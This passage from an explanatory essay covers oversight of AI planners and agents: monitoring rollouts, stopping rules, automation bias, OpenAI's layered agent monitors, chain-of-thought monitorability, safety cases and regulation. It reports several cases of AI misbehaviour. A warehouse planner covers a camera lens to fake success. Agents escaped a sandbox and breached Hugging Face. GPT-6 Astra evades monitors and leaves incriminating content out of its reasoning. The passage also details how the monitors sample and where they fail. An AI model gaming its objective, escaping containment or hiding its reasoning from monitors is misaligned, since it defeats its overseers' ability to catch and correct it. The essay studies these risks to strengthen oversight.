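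Limiting search can also make a guardrail more reliable. Suppose a cost predictor misses 10 per cent of dangerous plans, and one trusted plan in a million is dangerous. One trusted plan in ten million is therefore dangerous and passes the guardrail. A planner that searches every possible plan may find such a plan and choose it each time. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 that works only with plans that pass will choose such a plan at most about once in 100,000 decisions. The guardrail's error rate, which engineers measured on ordinary plans, remains useful because the quantiliser can't depart far from those plans.

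## What oversight does such a system need once it is running?

Limits on a planner's search depend on assumptions about its workplace, and the workplace will change. People or automatic monitors have to notice when those assumptions fail, early enough to stop the system.

Suppose the warehouse planner proposes to carry a crate down the aisle under the canopy, out of the ceiling camera's view. People or monitors could check this action at six points.

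| Point | What to check |
|---|---|
| Observation | Whether the photograph is recent and a second sensor agrees with it |
| Plan | Where the rollout leads, what the planner rejected, and how uncertain the model is |
| Just before an irreversible step | Whether the aisle is clear according to a sensor the planner doesn't use |
| Execution | Whether the robot is where the model predicted |
| Result | Whether the crate has arrived, according to something other than the camera behind the score |
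| Update | Whether the whole system is still safe after a change |

### What does a reviewer learn from an imagined future?

A rollout shows a reviewer what the planner predicts will happen, which a list of motor commands doesn't. The reviewer can then object to things the objective doesn't score. When the robot planned to hold a printed photograph over the lens, the objective scored only the last predicted image. A reviewer who watched the whole rollout would probably have seen the print moving towards the camera.

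However, a convincing rollout can be wrong about what matters most. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that strikingly realistic video may still be unreliable for control. If the model has lost track of the worker under the canopy, the reviewer will see a sharp picture of an empty aisle. Apparent success in a rollout is also weak evidence that the plan will work, because the planner's search favours rollouts that look successful.

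A single rollout can also fail to show a risk that the model has estimated correctly. If the model gives the crate a 10 per cent chance of falling, nine rollouts in ten will show a safe delivery. Thirty rollouts of the same plan have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one fall. Reviewers would therefore do better to see several rollouts, starting with the worst, and the best rejected plan for comparison.

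Even then, reviewers may accept the system's advice in place of their own judgement, a tendency called *automation bias*. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms and sorted them into standard categories of suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

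| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Reading mammograms differs from reviewing robot plans, so the percentages won't apply directly.

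People can also miss problems because a monitor stays silent. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students watched instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automatic aid responded to 97 per cent of certain important events. Students whose aid failed to flag those events responded to 59 per cent, although their instruments showed everything they needed.

A warehouse could ask reviewers to judge a route before they see the planner's score, and occasionally include plans known to be bad to measure how many the reviewers catch. They couldn't review everything, because a thousand decisions at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours. Human review makes most sense for new kinds of task and irreversible actions, while automatic monitors check the rest.

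### When should the robot stop?

A world model already predicts what will happen next, so one easy way to monitor the system is to compare each prediction with the next observation. The monitor can stop the robot or switch to a simpler controller when the two differ too much.

Suppose the robot makes 1,000 moves a day, and the gap between its predicted and measured position is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Suppose also that the errors on different moves are independent. A wheel then starts to slip and shifts every measurement by 6 cm. Four possible stopping rules perform as follows.

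| Stop if the gap is | False alarms before the fault | Average moves to notice the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4 cm | 46 a day | 1.2 |
| Above 6 cm | 2.7 a day | 2 |
| Above 8 cm | One every 16 days | 6.3 |
| Above 6 cm twice in a row | One every 137 days | 6 |

If a wheel slips once in 100 days, the second rule gives about 270 false alarms for every real one, and the staff will soon learn to press "continue". Requiring two large gaps in a row is better than raising the threshold to 8 cm, because it detects the fault slightly sooner and gives far fewer false alarms. The advantage shrinks if errors come in runs, for example because sunlight on the floor interferes with the camera all morning. Six moves may be acceptable for a worn wheel but far too many if a person is in the way.

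The monitor should also use the model's own uncertainty. Wang and colleagues divide this into uncertainty from randomness in the environment, such as which way a passing forklift will turn, and uncertainty from what the model hasn't learned. Because of the first kind, a large gap beside a busy junction may be normal. High uncertainty of the second kind is a reason to slow down before any gap appears, though an overconfident model won't show it.

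Comparing predictions with observations misses some of the worst failures. If the planner covers the camera lens as it planned to, the image matches the prediction exactly. A worker hidden under the canopy also causes no mismatch until she steps out. Detecting these failures requires a separate source of information, such as a scale in the loading bay or a sensor in the aisle.

The fallback needs its own testing, because stopping isn't always safe. A robot that freezes halfway up a ramp with a heavy load may roll back. A simpler controller might instead follow fixed rules to bring the robot slowly to level ground, using sensors that don't depend on the world model.

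Irreversible actions need a different rule, since a gap noticed afterwards comes too late. A simple approach is to ask a person whenever

probability of harm × cost of the harm > cost of asking.

If asking costs £2 of staff time and a dropped crate costs £200, the robot should ask when the risk of a drop is above 1 per cent. For an injury valued at £2 million, it should ask when the risk is above one in a million. No learned world model can be trusted to estimate a probability that small, so it is safer to always require an independent sensor or a person to confirm that the aisle is clear before the robot enters. The problem is easier to avoid with software agents, because developers can make many of their actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for a month or delaying outgoing messages.

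### How OpenAI monitors its agents

OpenAI has published the most detailed recent accounts of monitoring in operation. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that examines the whole course of a task instead of single actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue after a false alarm. Leaving this decision to the user is convenient, but it makes the last check depend on someone who wants the task finished.

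After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended monitoring to training and evaluation runs in which its stronger models use tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

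OpenAI's monitoring has several layers, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small probes first screen the model's internal activity, and OpenAI sets them to tolerate false alarms so that they miss less. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent examines anything suspicious in more detail. The reviewer also receives a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes don't flag. If the probes kept missing the same kind of misconduct, there would be about an even chance after 14 cases that at least one had reached the reviewer. Frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewer because of the probes' sensitivity.

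There is some evidence that this works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A September escape is a better test, because the designers already knew about the July attack. The system flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

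OpenAI has also built a central stop control for research workloads into the infrastructure that runs the models, so the control doesn't rely on each job to shut itself down. OpenAI says models stop producing output within 35 seconds of a stop command. But deciding to use the control can take much longer. If an alert takes 30 minutes and the decision another 30, an agent could continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble. A stop at that point may still interrupt a long attack, but a check has to block a single destructive command before it runs. All these figures come from OpenAI itself.

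### Written reasoning as a view of the plan

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act. For most of them, this *chain of thought* is the closest thing to a plan that a reviewer can read. *Monitorability* is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

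OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded monitors in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from such tests, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions overall. The company still took the trend seriously and called for ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

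Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would copy and extend Astra's new network design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They said the design had not necessarily made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company behind Astra to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

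Training can also make a model harder to monitor if it rewards reasoning that looks innocent. OpenAI's training guidelines therefore recommend that automated graders not see the written reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This removes one direct incentive to hide a plan, though a model might still learn to hide one in other ways. Although reasoning that describes an attack is good evidence of danger, harmless-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that the system is safe.

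In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, OpenAI went further, suggesting that companies agree shared limits on AI capability and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The criteria for the first limit would focus on monitorability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

OpenAI would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this score can't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A limit based only on prediction would therefore miss much of what optimisation adds to a predictor, and OpenAI would also use other tests.

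### Why should an update need fresh approval?

Improving one component can make the whole system worse. In the warehouse, covering the lens became the best plan when an accurate model replaced the crude one, but a test of the new model's predictions would have shown only an improvement.

Changing the objective can have a similar effect, because the planner may start to use parts of the model that it didn't use before. A stronger planner can find plans that the old one missed. Approval therefore has to cover a specific combination of world model, objective and planner, and a change to any of them requires testing the whole system again.

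Updates can also make the monitor give more false alarms. If retraining increases the standard deviation of the position error from 2 cm to 3 cm, the rule that stops the robot when the error reaches 6 cm will go from 2.7 false alarms a day to about 46. The staff might respond by loosening the rule just when the robot's behaviour is least familiar.

A system that retrains itself after every shift changes too often for anyone to approve it. It would be safer to collect data continuously but release new versions only at intervals. Engineers could first run each new version alongside the old one without letting it control anything, then test it in closed loop behind barriers, and keep the old version ready in case they need to switch back.

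Some rules already address changes made to a system after its first assessment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under EU rules for general-purpose models, OpenAI has committed to revising its published safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a new conformity assessment, a formal check against the law's requirements, after a substantial modification. A change doesn't count as substantial if the developer specified it in advance and the first assessment covered it. That exception is practical for routine retraining, but it will protect people only if the first assessment tested the combinations that retraining might produce.

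### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea while a model is still being trained. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, since they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

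卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's proposed procedure for overseeing training runs. The team responsible for a run writes its case for alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the first team has to answer. The senior reviewers, who include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem could invalidate the argument, OpenAI would be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

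The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a deployed agent needs a separate safety case. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed them but doubted that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his concerns is the reliance on listing risks, which is a serious objection for combined systems because a planner may find a way to cause harm that nobody listed. He also wanted blocked attempts at misconduct to count as incidents, which would give investigators more near misses to learn from.

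By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model advanced to the next stage. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

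### What do regulators require?

Vehicle regulators have already had to decide when a simulation counts as evidence. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle rules shared by many countries. The forum's guidelines for validating automated driving combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release. A manufacturer that relies on simulation has to show that the simulation is credible by assessing what it can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended test.

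The UNECE guidelines aren't binding by themselves, but the EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require a similar credibility assessment. A learned world model can in principle meet such a standard, but it's harder to show where it stops being accurate than it is for a simulator with hand-written physics.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include keeping logs, letting people intervene or stop the system, and making overseers aware of automation bias. These duties are already law, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as safety components of electricity networks, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Road vehicles remain mostly under vehicle-approval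 law. Whether a world model is high-risk depends on its use, so the duties could apply to a model in a power grid but not to the same model in a video game.

| Practice | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of OpenAI's tool-using agents | In force as company policy |
| Safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs | Proposed in September; OpenAI reports that it has introduced them |
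| Outside assessors inside OpenAI | Agreements signed for a first phase |
| Credibility checks on simulations of automated vehicles | UNECE guidance; binding under EU approval rules |
| The AI Act's high-risk duties | Law, but not applicable until December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Industry standard for monitorability | Proposal |
| Shared limits on AI capability | Proposal |
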